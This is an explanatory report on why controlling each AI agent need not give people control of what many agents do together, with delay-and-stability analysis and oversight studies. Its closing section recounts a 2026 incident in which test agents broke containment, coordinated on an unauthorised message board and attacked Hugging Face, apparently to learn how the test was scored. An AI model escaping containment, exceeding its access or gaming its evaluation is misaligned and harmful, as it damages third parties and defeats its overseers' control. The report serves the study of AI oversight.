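# When the joint effects of many AI agents outpace the people who direct them

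## Controlling one AI and controlling what many AIs do together

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a multi-step task for someone and chooses the steps itself. It may find and book a flight, write and run software, or buy and sell shares. Much AI safety research is about whether a single agent does what the people it works for ask, and whether they can correct it or switch it off. Another problem arises when many people's agents interact in a market or over a shared network. Even if each agent does exactly what its owner asks, the agents together may cause something that no owner asked for, faster than the owners can notice it and change their instructions.

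Economists and lawyers call someone who acts through another person a *principal*. In this report, the principal is the person or organisation that an AI agent acts for and takes instructions from. The agent is the principal's *delegate*.

Suppose four hundred investors each hold a thousand shares in the same company, and each has a trading agent. An investor can tell her agent to hold, to sell at once, or to sell if the price drops below some level. The agent follows her instruction, and she can change it whenever she likes. One afternoon the price slips a little, to a level at which some agents have instructions to sell. Their sales lower the price enough to trigger sales by other agents, and so on, until all 400,000 shares have come onto the market and the price has lost a third of its value. The whole fall takes less than a minute, while many of the investors are at lunch.

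No investor wanted this, and no agent disobeyed. An investor who happened to be watching could have stopped her own agent, but that would only have cut the shares for sale from 400,000 to 399,000, and the price would have fallen almost as far. If two hundred investors had done the same in the first ten seconds, the selling might well have stopped. The four hundred investors had the power to stop the fall together, but each controlled only her own agent.

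*Individual control* means that a principal can instruct its own delegate, have the instructions followed, and revise them. All the investors have this throughout. *Collective control* means that the principals together can notice a joint outcome they do not want and change it, which the investors cannot do during that minute. The fall is an *aggregate effect*, an outcome that many delegates produce together and none produces alone. Aggregate effects are often welcome. On an ordinary day, the same market gives every investor a price at which she can sell, and nobody sets that price either. Collective control requires only that the principals can stop an outcome they object to, not that anyone steer the price from moment to moment.

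### What being in control consists of

Writers on the loss of control to AI often leave "control" undefined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this and defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. A person doesn't control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, or a lottery by winning it once, because they can't win it reliably. The definition concerns what people can get done, and obedient machines are at most a means to that. People can therefore lose control through a disruption alone, without any AI gaining control.

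On this account, achieving a goal reliably requires a repeating loop of sensing the state of the world, deciding what to do about it, and intervening. Thermostats and governments both run such loops. The loop also needs enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs it, a requirement that Chin and colleagues take from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Capacity includes speed. In their example, a heating system that reads the temperature only once a year will leave the room cold even if its sensor is accurate and its boiler is powerful. An intervention can also fail because it comes too late, as when a doctor chooses the right antibiotic but the patient receives it after the infection has spread.

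Each investor has a loop of this kind for her own holding. She sees her position, decides, and sends an instruction that her agent carries out. As a group, the investors have only parts of such a loop for the price. They can all see the price if they are looking, but they have no way to decide anything together, and they would have to intervene through several hundred separate messages.

Whether someone is in control therefore depends on which person and which goal we mean. Control of the parts and control of the whole can each exist without the other. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who, with a dog, moves a herd where he wants it without controlling each sheep. The investors are in the reverse position because each controls their own AI, but none controls what the AIs do together.

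Two booksellers on Amazon used automatic repricing systems that reacted to each other on the same book and drove its price above $23 million. Chin and colleagues classify this as a misalignment of goals between two participants in one marketplace. It is also an aggregate effect, since neither system would have reached that price alone, though with only two systems it is about the smallest one possible. The harm was an unsold book, so the case shows only that such effects can happen.

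At the other end of the scale is humanity, which Chin and colleagues observe has no defined seat of authority and no designed control loop. Humanity can still sometimes control its combined effects. Scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer began slowly to recover after the bans took effect. The damage was the combined effect of billions of people's actions, so even a very large and loosely organised group can sometimes exercise this kind of control. The framework gives limited help in explaining when, because it covers the parts of a control loop but leaves the dynamics of many interacting agents to further work.

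### From each AI to all of them

Even if every AI system obeys its principal, humanity may not stay in control of AI. Inferring control of the whole from control of each system has the form of a *fallacy of composition*, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each part must be true of the whole. Any one spectator at a football match sees better by standing up, but they do not all see better when they all stand. Some properties do carry over from parts to whole: if every tile on a floor is blue, the floor is blue. Calling the inference a fallacy therefore settles little until one has asked what would have to be true for control to carry over.

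A fair amount would have to be true, and the investors show how each requirement can fail:

- Somebody must be able to see the joint outcome, or see it coming. An investor's agent reports her own trades to her. The total of everyone's instructions to sell appears on nobody's screen.
- The principals must more or less agree about which outcomes they do not want. An investor who has bet on a fall is delighted.
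- They must be willing to act. An investor may wish that nobody would sell and still, if others are going to, want to be the first.
- Their new instructions, taken together, must be able to change the outcome. If the four hundred hold only a small part of the shares on sale, they can all stop selling and the price will go on falling.
- The people who bear the outcome must be among the principals, or have principals who will act for them. The company's employees own no shares and instruct no agents. "Humanity" includes them.
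- All of this must happen before the damage does.

The conclusion may still be true, because the missing premises hold in many ordinary settings. If four hundred agents try to book tables at the same restaurant, it fills up and the owners who miss out eat somewhere else. Obedience also still matters. If the trading agents ignored new instructions, the investors could not stop a fall by issuing them, however promptly they did so. But obedience is only one of several conditions for control, and anyone who argues from "each AI obeys" to "we are in control" has to explain how the others are met.

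*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that controlling each AI may not keep people in control of what many AIs do together. In its account, people have some influence over economies, states and cultures because they act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they are needed. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to treat people tolerably. As AI takes over the work, both sources of influence weaken. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits comes to resemble one that lives on oil revenue, which has less need to look after its citizens. Competition puts firms and governments that keep people involved at a disadvantage, and a loss of influence in one domain spreads to others, because money affects policy and policy affects culture. The process could end with people permanently unable to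 command resources or influence outcomes. This could happen without any AI rebelling, even if every system successfully follows the local specification of its goals. The paper concludes that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient".

This argument rests on incentives and historical parallels. Nobody has observed the end state, and the paper lists measuring how far the process has gone as work still to be done. It also lists faithful AI delegates as a possible remedy, because they could advocate for people while keeping up with the competition. Its position is therefore that obedient delegates would help but might well not be enough.

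David Duvenaud, a co-author, wrote that even fully aligned personal AI representatives would not necessarily be able to solve important collective action problems in people's favour, though he was not certain of this. In such problems, everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each is tempted not to. He thinks the answer depends mainly on whether these problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, which is an empirical question. He imagines local powers in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also compete to be the first to commit to positions they cannot retreat from, or turn down a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear of where it would eventually leave their side.

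Some critics think the thesis is too pessimistic. They argue that a properly obedient AI extends its user's powers, and that users with these greater powers would see the danger and start working on it. That may be right about dangers that build up over years, but it is less convincing about a fall in prices that is over in a minute, unless users let their agents deal with it without them. In that case, it matters what the agents have been told to do.

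### Lateness on its own

The share price example and the disempowerment thesis both show how people could control each AI without controlling what all of them do together, but for different reasons. In the disempowerment thesis, people may have years to notice the problem, but they lack leverage and the ability to act together against their separate interests. Speed is one factor among many. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to run too fast, and on too large a scale, for close human oversight, and they expect regulators to fall behind. The four hundred investors have all the leverage they need and may even agree about the fall, but they act too late.

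One way to tell these problems apart is to imagine the same market trading only once a week. If the investors' only problem was reacting too late, they would now have days to talk and agree to stop selling. But if each investor wanted to get out before the others, they would still sell at the next session. Real cases usually involve some of both problems.

To isolate the effect of timing, suppose that every AI agent obeys its principal perfectly, which is more than today's agents do. If principals can still lose control of the agents' combined effect, making the agents more obedient won't restore it. Anyone who wants to prevent the loss has to look at how quickly the effect arrives and how quickly people can respond.

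The worry that people will act too late to control their machines long predates AI agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that because people act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He granted that people can in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but a machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it was doing it, and by then criticism is of no use. He compared this to a driver whose car may hit a wall before he can see it and stop.

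The power to intervene does not help someone who lacks the information to use it. Wiener illustrated this with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he receives no signal of where his limbs are. His second example was the owner of a bottle factory who sets it to produce as many bottles as possible. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory did what he had set it to do, and he could have shut it down on any day of those six months. It was slow compared with a trading agent, but it still produced bottles faster than the information he needed reached him.

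Each of Wiener's examples has a single machine and somebody in a position to stop it. Suppose instead that there are four hundred such factories, each with its own owner. An owner who walks through her warehouse every morning knows her own stock, but she doesn't know that the country has more bottles than it can use, because the glut exists only in the total. When she does find out, closing her factory removes only one four-hundredth of the production. The owners as a group are too late if, once anyone can detect the glut, they take longer to stop enough factories than the glut takes to ruin them.

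## The timescale condition and the argument it belongs to

Whether the four hundred factory owners are too late depends on two durations. It helps to measure both from the moment someone with suitable data could first have detected the aggregate effect.

*Available time* runs from that moment until the effect crosses the limit the principals want to keep it below. *Response time* runs from the same moment until revised instructions change the effect. The *timescale condition* is that response time is shorter than available time. If the glut becomes detectable in January and ruins the owners in June, they have five months. If they need seven months to notice it, agree on cuts and close enough factories, they fail to meet the condition by two months, however well each of them runs her own plant.

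Response time starts when detection becomes possible, so it includes any time when nobody is looking. An investor who is at lunch for an hour may have a response time of an hour, even if she can send an instruction in two seconds. Response time ends only when the effect changes. If two hundred investors have to act before the selling stops, the group's response time is that of the two-hundredth investor to act.

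Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, model a single AI agent that adjusts a control system while the system is running. In their model, the time the agent spends computing, adapting its parameters, calling outside tools, switching strategy, reorganising its workflow and revising its goals adds up, and the total delay reduces the system's margin of stability. A person who has to read a report, ring a colleague and write a new instruction adds more delay.

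Meeting the condition is not enough for collective control, because principals also need agreement and leverage. But if they can prevent a harm only by responding to it, and they fail the condition, they can't prevent that harm even with agreement and leverage.

### The argument in five premises

The timescale condition belongs to an argument that runs as follows.

1. Delegates' actions interact and produce aggregate effects.
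2. People can find out about some of these effects only by observing them.
3. Principals control such an effect only if they can correct it after they have observed it.
4. Correction takes some minimum time.
5. Interaction between machines can make the available time shorter than that minimum.

Therefore, individual control need not add up to collective control.

The conclusion is that control need not add up, so a single clear case would establish it. The argument does not show how often control fails to add up, or how badly.

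Premise 3 is conceptual. If nobody can foresee an outcome, the only chance to change it comes after it has begun. Standing instructions are a problem for this premise, because a rule given in advance may correct the outcome before any person has observed anything.

The other premises are empirical, but some are more certain than others. Delegates clearly do interact, as the two booksellers' repricing systems did. It is nearly a truism that correction takes *some* time, because sensing, deciding and acting all take time. But the argument depends on how much time correction takes, which can only be found by measurement. Premise 5 compares that time with the speed of actual effects, and most of the disagreement about the argument should be over this premise.

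What people can foresee depends on the information they have and the models they have built, so premise 2 is not a general truth about complex systems. It may be true of a market this year and false next year. Nobody had collected all four hundred investors' instructions beforehand, but anyone who had could have worked out that a small slip in the price would set off a collapse.

The argument also needs premises 2 and 5 to be true of the *same* effect, which must be both surprising and fast. Tickets for a popular concert sell out within minutes, but the organisers expect this and can limit purchases in advance. Nobody foresaw the damage to the ozone layer, but it built up over decades, so governments had time to act. Evidence that some effects are surprising and that others are fast wouldn't be enough.

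### Time enough to stop

The simplest correction is a single instruction to stop. Suppose that the customers of a bank have AI agents looking after their savings, and that the agents have started to withdraw money, each one reacting to the withdrawals of the others. The total withdrawn doubles every *d*. The customers can detect the run once it has taken a share *D* of the deposits, and the bank fails when it has taken a share *H*. After *n* doublings the run has taken D × 2ⁿ, which equals H when *n* is the base-2 logarithm of H/D. So

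available time = d × log₂(H/D)

If the customers can detect the run at 1% and the bank fails at 50%, H/D is 50 and the run must double 5.6 times between detection and failure. The customers have 56 minutes if the run doubles every ten minutes, and 5.6 days if it doubles every day.

The same formula shows how much damage a delay does, and that the problem looks small for most of the time available to stop it. If the run doubles every ten minutes and the customers take half an hour to stop it, it has taken 8% of the deposits. If they take an hour, it has taken 64% and the bank has already failed.

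Even a large improvement in detection adds relatively little time. If the customers could detect the run at 0.1% instead of 1%, a tenfold improvement, they would gain log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings, which is 33 minutes if the run doubles every ten minutes. To double their available time by detection alone, they would have to spot the run at 0.02%, when it would be hard to tell from an ordinary morning's withdrawals. Slowing the run so that it doubled every twenty minutes would also double their time.

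The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but a bank run has to slow down eventually because there is only so much money to withdraw. If it slows smoothly along a logistic curve, as epidemics often do, it takes 6.6 of its initial doubling times to get from 1% to 50%, and the customers have 66 minutes instead of 56. If the agents withdraw faster as the news spreads, the customers have less time. The formula also assumes that the instruction to stop ends the withdrawals completely, and that H is the right threshold, which depends partly on whether people can undo the damage afterwards.

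### Steering with old information

Often people want to keep the joint outcome near some level while their delegates carry on working, rather than stop the activity altogether. Savers still want to be able to withdraw their money, for example, and investors still want a market to trade in. People therefore have to correct the outcome repeatedly, each time using information that is already out of date.

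Control theorists describe this with an equation in which the present rate of change depends partly on the past:

x′(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − T)

Here *x* is how far the outcome is from the level people want, and x′ is how quickly that distance is changing. The term a x(t), with *a* positive, is the effect's own growth. Without correction, *x* would double every 0.69/a. The other term is the correction, which is proportional to the value of *x* a time *T* earlier, where *T* is the total delay between an event and the arrival of the response. The number *k*, which engineers call the *gain*, is the strength of the correction.

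If aT is 1 or more, no gain will bring *x* back to zero and keep it there. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) proves this before studying more complicated systems. Since *a* is 0.69 divided by the doubling time, the delay has to be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose the correction would exactly cancel the growth if the information were fresh, so that *k* equals *a*. While *x* is rising at a speed *s*, the reading people use is too low by *s* × *T*, so growth of *a* × *s* × *T* goes uncorrected. If *aT* is more than 1, this leftover growth is faster than *s*, and the rise speeds up.

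Correcting more strongly doesn't compensate for a delay. The gain has to be greater than *a*, because otherwise the correction would be too weak even without a delay, but the longest tolerable delay shrinks as the gain rises. Kunisch and Rodrigues also give this limit for each gain *k*, which is arccos(a/k) divided by √(k² − a²). The limit is almost 1.44 doubling times for a gain only slightly above *a*, 0.87 for a gain of twice *a*, and 0.40 for a gain of five times *a*.

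If withdrawals at the bank double every ten minutes, customers have 56 minutes to stop them but must respond within about 14 minutes to steer them. Customers who take half an hour to respond can still shut the withdrawals down, but they can't hold them at a moderate level by responding in proportion to what they last saw.

A more sophisticated controller can also use the trend in the readings and its own past corrections. Engineers call the longest delay a given controller can withstand its *delay margin*, and the controller has to work at every delay up to that limit. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) points out that the best achievable margin is infinite for a system that settles down by itself, because doing nothing is good enough. For a system with a single source of instability that grows at a rate *p*, the best margin that any linear controller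 can achieve is 2/p, or 2.9 doubling times, which is twice the limit for simple proportional correction. The margin is shorter if corrections at first push the outcome the wrong way. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) gives an example in which the limit is 2/p − 2/z, where a smaller *z* means a more troublesome wrong-way response.

### Corrections that cause the problem

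Late correction can do harm even when the outcome has no tendency to run away. Setting *a* to zero leaves

x′(t) = −k x(t − T)

in which nothing moves the outcome except people's attempts to put it right. What happens depends on *k* multiplied by *T*. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out the possibilities. If kT is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, a steady initial error dies away smoothly. Between 0.37 and π/2, or about 1.57, the outcome overshoots and swings back and forth, but the swings die away. Above 1.57, they get bigger without limit. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) gives the same upper limit for stability.

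Suppose the bottle manufacturers adjust their output using statistics on the national surplus that are three months old. If together they aim to remove 10% of the reported surplus each month, kT is 0.3 and the surplus shrinks smoothly. At 40% a month, kT is 1.2 and a shortage follows the glut before the market settles. At 60% a month, kT is 1.8 and the market swings between gluts and shortages, each worse than the last.

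The arithmetic is even simpler if people take a reading at the start of each period and act on it until the next one. If they remove exactly the surplus they measured, none is left at the end of the period. If they remove one and a half times the surplus, they end with a shortage half as large as the surplus was. If they remove more than twice the surplus, the shortage is larger than the surplus was.

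In a group, the gains add up, so the *k* in the equation is the combined strength of everyone's response, and each owner chooses only her own part of it. If each of four hundred owners cuts production by the amount that would be right if she alone were responding, the combined correction is four hundred times too strong. Each owner may be right about her own factory, and even about the size of the glut, but she doesn't know what the others are about to do.

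Eslami and Yu reach a related conclusion. Stability in their model depends on several quantities together, including the total delay, how fast the agent adapts and how often it switches strategy. The longer the delay, the less often the agent can safely switch. If different agents set these quantities without sharing information, no single agent could in general check or enforce the stability condition. The agents would need either a supervisor or an agreed budget that limits how much each may contribute. The model itself has only one agent, and Eslami and Yu have not yet worked out the extension to several. Meeting the condition guarantees stability, but a system may be stable without meeting it.

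Real principals would not all respond after the same delay. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (Bernard and Crauste, 2014) shows that if the outcome would be stable with everyone responding after the average delay, it is also stable when the delays are spread out around that average. The average is therefore a safe figure to use for steering of this simple kind. It can be very misleading for stopping, which has to wait for the two-hundredth investor even if the average response is quick.

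### What a forecast can do

The limits on proportional correction assume that people respond to past conditions. They could instead respond to a forecast of conditions when their correction will take effect. Kunisch and Rodrigues use this method to counteract a known delay. Their controller runs a model forward by *T* from an estimate of the present state, accounting for corrections it has already sent that have not yet taken effect. It then chooses the correction that suits the predicted state.

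If the model is exact and the delay is known, the limit of 1.44 doubling times disappears, because each correction fits the situation at the time it takes effect. But forecasting can't make the first correction arrive sooner. An unexpected disturbance still grows for the whole of the first delay, whatever anyone predicts after it begins, so the window for stopping it stays the same.

In the simple equation, forecasting ahead by *T* means doubling the present reading once for each doubling time in the delay, then subtracting the effect of the corrections already on their way. This multiplies any error in the reading as well. The error doubles with a delay of one doubling time, grows 32-fold with five, and grows about a thousandfold with ten. Mistakes in the model also grow with the delay. Underestimating the growth rate by a tenth makes the forecast 7% too low one doubling time ahead and 50%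 too low ten doubling times ahead.

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that when a disturbance grows at rate *p* and the controller has a delay *T*, the worst-case amplification of measurement errors is at least e^(pT), however clever the controller is. This bound again doubles with each doubling time in the delay.

Their example is a person balancing a stick upright on one hand, with a delay of about 0.3 seconds, most of which comes from vision. Short sticks are harder to balance because they fall faster, so the lean grows more during the delay. On their formula, the worst-case amplification is at least 2.6 for a stick one and a half metres long and at least 6.7 for a stick a quarter of that length. A long stick can also be harder to balance than a shorter one if the person looks low down on the long stick but near the top of the short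 one. Principals who watch a poor indicator may be in a similar position, even if their information is up to date.

Forecasting therefore helps only if people have a good model, and premise 2 is about effects that people cannot foresee. People who did not foresee a bank run may still be able to forecast its course once it has begun, because bank runs resemble each other. But for a kind of effect that nobody has seen before, they would have to build the model from the first few readings, which are small and mostly noise.

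### Delay and the problems people mistake for it

Chin and colleagues call one form of lateness *insufficient time variety*, using Ashby's term "variety" for the capacity to counter disturbances. Examples are the heating system that reads the temperature too rarely and a security guard who passes an entrance every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes to break in.

A group of principals fails the timescale condition when it has too little time variety for the aggregate effect it faces. Chin and colleagues treat a late intervention, such as delayed surgery, as a separate kind of failure, in the acting part of the control loop. The timescale condition doesn't need this separate category because response time covers the whole loop, from when the aggregate effect becomes detectable to when the intervention takes effect. The condition also defines how much time variety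 is enough, by comparing the duration of the loop with the available time.

People often also call humans "too slow" for machines when they simply have too much to review. A second reviewer can halve a backlog of AI agents' decisions, just as more launchers can help a missile defence that can shoot down any single missile but may be overwhelmed by a thousand at once. But a second reviewer doesn't help if reviewing a single decision takes an hour and the harm arrives in ten minutes. The two problems overlap, because time spent waiting in a queue is part of the response time.

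People can also see something in time but not understand it. In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Chin and colleagues report that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. That is enough time to stop a car travelling at an ordinary town speed. A faster sensor would not by itself have fixed these failures.

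People may also see the danger, understand it and have no power to act. Before the space shuttle Challenger took off in 1986, engineers correctly identified the risk that its seals would fail in the cold, but NASA's managers launched it anyway. The engineers warned them in time but lacked the authority to stop the launch, and another week of warnings might not have changed that.

Leong and Doyle describe an experiment that shows the effect of delay when the power to act stays the same. If you keep your head still and shake your hand in front of your eyes, the hand looks blurred. It looks much sharper if you keep it still and shake your head at the same speed. The same muscles move your eyes in both cases. But your eyes follow a moving hand using vision, which is slow, while a reflex from the inner ear steadies them with hardly any delay when your head moves.

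### Fast agents and fast effects

Neither clock in the timescale condition measures how fast a single agent works. An agent that acts in a millisecond and one that acts once a month can both contribute to an effect that leaves people an hour to respond.

Suppose a hundred thousand savers each have an agent that compares interest rates once a month and moves the money if another bank pays more. Each agent is slow, but if they all check on the first of the month, a bank that has just cut its rate may lose most of its deposits within hours. The reverse can happen among shops whose pricing agents change prices every few seconds in response to each other. The average price may rise by only 1% a month, taking almost six years to double, so regulators and shoppers would have a long time to notice and object. Someone who judged the danger by how quickly each agent acts would watch the shops and overlook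 the bank.

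## How long principals take to notice and respond

Correction takes some minimum time (premise 4), which depends on five steps. Somebody has to notice the effect, trace it to the delegates producing it, and decide what to do. Enough principals then have to agree, and their new instructions have to take effect. The bottle manufacturers who needed seven months might have spent two of them waiting for statistics that showed a glut, half a month finding out that overproduction had caused it, and half a month deciding on cuts. Persuading their rivals to cut as well might have taken three months, and closing the production lines one more.

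People can sometimes respond without first tracing the cause. A manufacturer who sees unsold bottles piling up can stop production without knowing why they are piling up, and a bank can freeze all withdrawals without knowing whose agents started the run. This saves time, but it also stops people who were doing no harm.

People may take much longer to respond than they need to. If one team takes a week because nobody reads its alerts, a team that reads them could respond sooner. The argument depends on the delay that would remain even if people had prepared well, so evidence from real delays has to be interpreted with care.

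### Watching one agent

In driving simulators, people usually take over from an automated car within a few seconds of being alerted, but they take longer if they have been busy with something else. This is close to the fastest that human supervision can be, because an alarm sounds, the danger is on the road ahead, the controls are within reach and nobody else has to agree.

People do much worse when they have to notice the problem themselves. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the rare jumps that were twice as long as usual. They missed more of these long jumps after the first half hour. Someone who supervises a reliable machine has a similar job, because almost everything they see is in order.

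People who supervise AI agents often don't watch them at all. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee agents that write software. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, lasted about an hour each. Twelve developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all but one used agents several times a week.

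The developers did most of their supervising before and after the agent worked. Beforehand, they drafted a plan with it, split large tasks into small ones and gave it standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete. Afterwards, they checked the code. They rarely monitored an agent while it was running, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. A few relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway was also unreliable. One developer found that the agent didn't recover even when given the right information, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

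This may have been a sensible way to work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers saw little need to watch because the tasks were small and the agents finished them quickly. But it means that the longer the task, the longer a mistake can go unnoticed. If an agent goes wrong at a random point in a two-hour task, and its principal looks only at the end, the mistake goes unseen for an hour on average. Reviewing the work then takes more time. The developers found code they hadn't written harder to understand, and some reviewed all of it again after each fix in case the agent had changed something else.

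The study covered seventeen heavy users at well-resourced companies, so it can't show how common these habits are, and it didn't time anyone. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble. That is plausible, though such users may also give their agents less to do.

The larger problem with aggregate effects is that each principal reviews only her own agent's work. Suppose ten thousand agents are each adding a calendar to a different website, and all of them choose the same free component, which has a security flaw. Each developer who checks the result sees one reasonable choice, but nobody sees that ten thousand websites now share the flaw.

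An approval step, where the agent waits for a person's permission before it acts, can prevent a single harmful action but doesn't solve this problem. Each of the ten thousand developers would probably have approved the calendar, since she could see nothing wrong with the choice. Somebody would have to look at many approvals together to catch the aggregate effect.

### Getting others to act

A principal can correct her own delegate without anyone's agreement, but to correct an aggregate effect she usually needs other principals to act too. One of the four hundred investors can withdraw only 0.25% of the shares on sale, and one of ten thousand equal investors only 0.01%. The total varies by more than that from minute to minute, so she can't tell whether she has helped.

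Waiting for other people takes time even if they all want the same thing. Suppose each investor takes half an hour on average to notice the fall and withdraw her order, independently of the others. Suppose also that their times follow an exponential distribution, in which most people act fairly soon and a few take much longer. The time until a share *f* of a large group has acted is then

30 minutes × ln(1 / (1 − f))

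where ln is the natural logarithm. Half of the investors have acted after 21 minutes and nine-tenths after 69 minutes. The last of the four hundred acts after about three and a quarter hours on average. Two groups of equally quick people can therefore have very different response times, depending on how many of them have to act before the outcome changes.

In practice, the times people take to notice and respond are not independent. The group is faster when a news report alerts everyone at once, and slower when a fall happens at night and nearly everyone is asleep.

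The calculation also assumes that each investor acts as soon as she notices, but she may prefer to wait for the others. If each of the four hundred will stop selling only after a hundred others have stopped, nobody stops, even though they all want the same outcome. They need a way to act together, and they may not know who the other investors are. Finding each other, choosing a plan and trusting the rest to keep to it can take far longer than sending an instruction.

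Because of this step, measurements of one person supervising one machine are a poor guide to how fast a group can respond. The time this step takes is also the hardest to estimate in general, because investors who have agreed in advance to follow one person's decision might need only seconds, while investors with conflicting interests might never agree. Cases where many agents have the same principal are a better test of the other steps, because a single decision can stop all the agents.

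### Twelve hundred agents with one principal

One such case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but containment failed. The agents exchanged messages, and many attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

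Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board that nobody had authorised (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

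OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates below. The time of the last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI observes an agent using an earlier message board, and some disallowed internet access. |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to agents in the same type of test. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
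| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage. OpenAI takes the affected service offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start a new message board. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face's production servers. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recorded action in the attack takes place, after Hugging Face has cut network access. |
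| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity on its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were the likely source. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly. |

OpenAI began stopping the test just over eleven days after the first message appeared on the new board on 8 July. Almost eleven of those days, about 98% of the delay, passed before its staff noticed. Once the alert arrived on Sunday 19 July, they took just over five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. Counting from 8 July is generous to OpenAI, since one of its teams had observed an earlier message board in May.

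Other agent activity on OpenAI's own systems set off the alert of 19 July, nearly six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The later technical report shows that the team did find unusual behaviour itself, but connected it to Hugging Face only after the two companies compared what they knew.

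A single message would have been enough to show that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, so the number of messages can't explain why OpenAI took so long to notice. The volume did make the incident hard to understand. The agents sent more than 13,000 messages and files a day, and someone reading one every ten seconds would need about five working weeks to read them all.

#### Deciding, and telling the right people

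In June, OpenAI's responders noticed the activity, linked it to the test and to an improvised message board, and decided to let the test continue. A faster alert would have led them to the same decision sooner. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

When OpenAI dealt with the second alert in early July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or its significance, although others in the company had known about the board since May. An organisation counts as one principal here because it can give all its agents the same instruction, but its staff still have to pass information to each other. A company may therefore take weeks to put together what its own people know, even when it has no other principal to persuade.

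#### Tracing the source

Hugging Face stopped the attack before it knew the source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had not identified the model behind the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence linking the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this request. The two companies had no reason to disagree and made the connection on the day they compared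 their evidence, a week after the attack had ended.

Hugging Face sped up part of the tracing by using AI tools to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. It lost some time because the first commercial models it tried refused to process the attack logs, and it had to switch to a model it could run on its own servers.

Finding out why the agents had behaved as they did took even longer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They had some 1,300 transcripts to analyse, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They published on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has acknowledged that a full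 investigation of such an incident, including whether particular training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months. People can stop an attack without knowing why the agents carried it out, but they need that knowledge to be confident that new instructions will prevent another.

#### Making the correction last

OpenAI's response to the second alert looked successful at first, but the correction didn't last. Staff took the affected service offline within the day, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they had found. Agents started the new message board about two and a half days after the rebuilt service came online.

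The later shutdown also took effect in stages, over ten days, even with one principal giving the orders. OpenAI's responders began stopping the test on 19 July and had blocked new runs by the next day. By 23 July, the company reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It then found another version of the model still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

#### How Hugging Face compares

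Hugging Face was not the agents' principal, so it could block them but couldn't give them new instructions. It still responded much faster than OpenAI. About 58 hours passed between the agents' first access to Hugging Face's internal data and their last recorded action.

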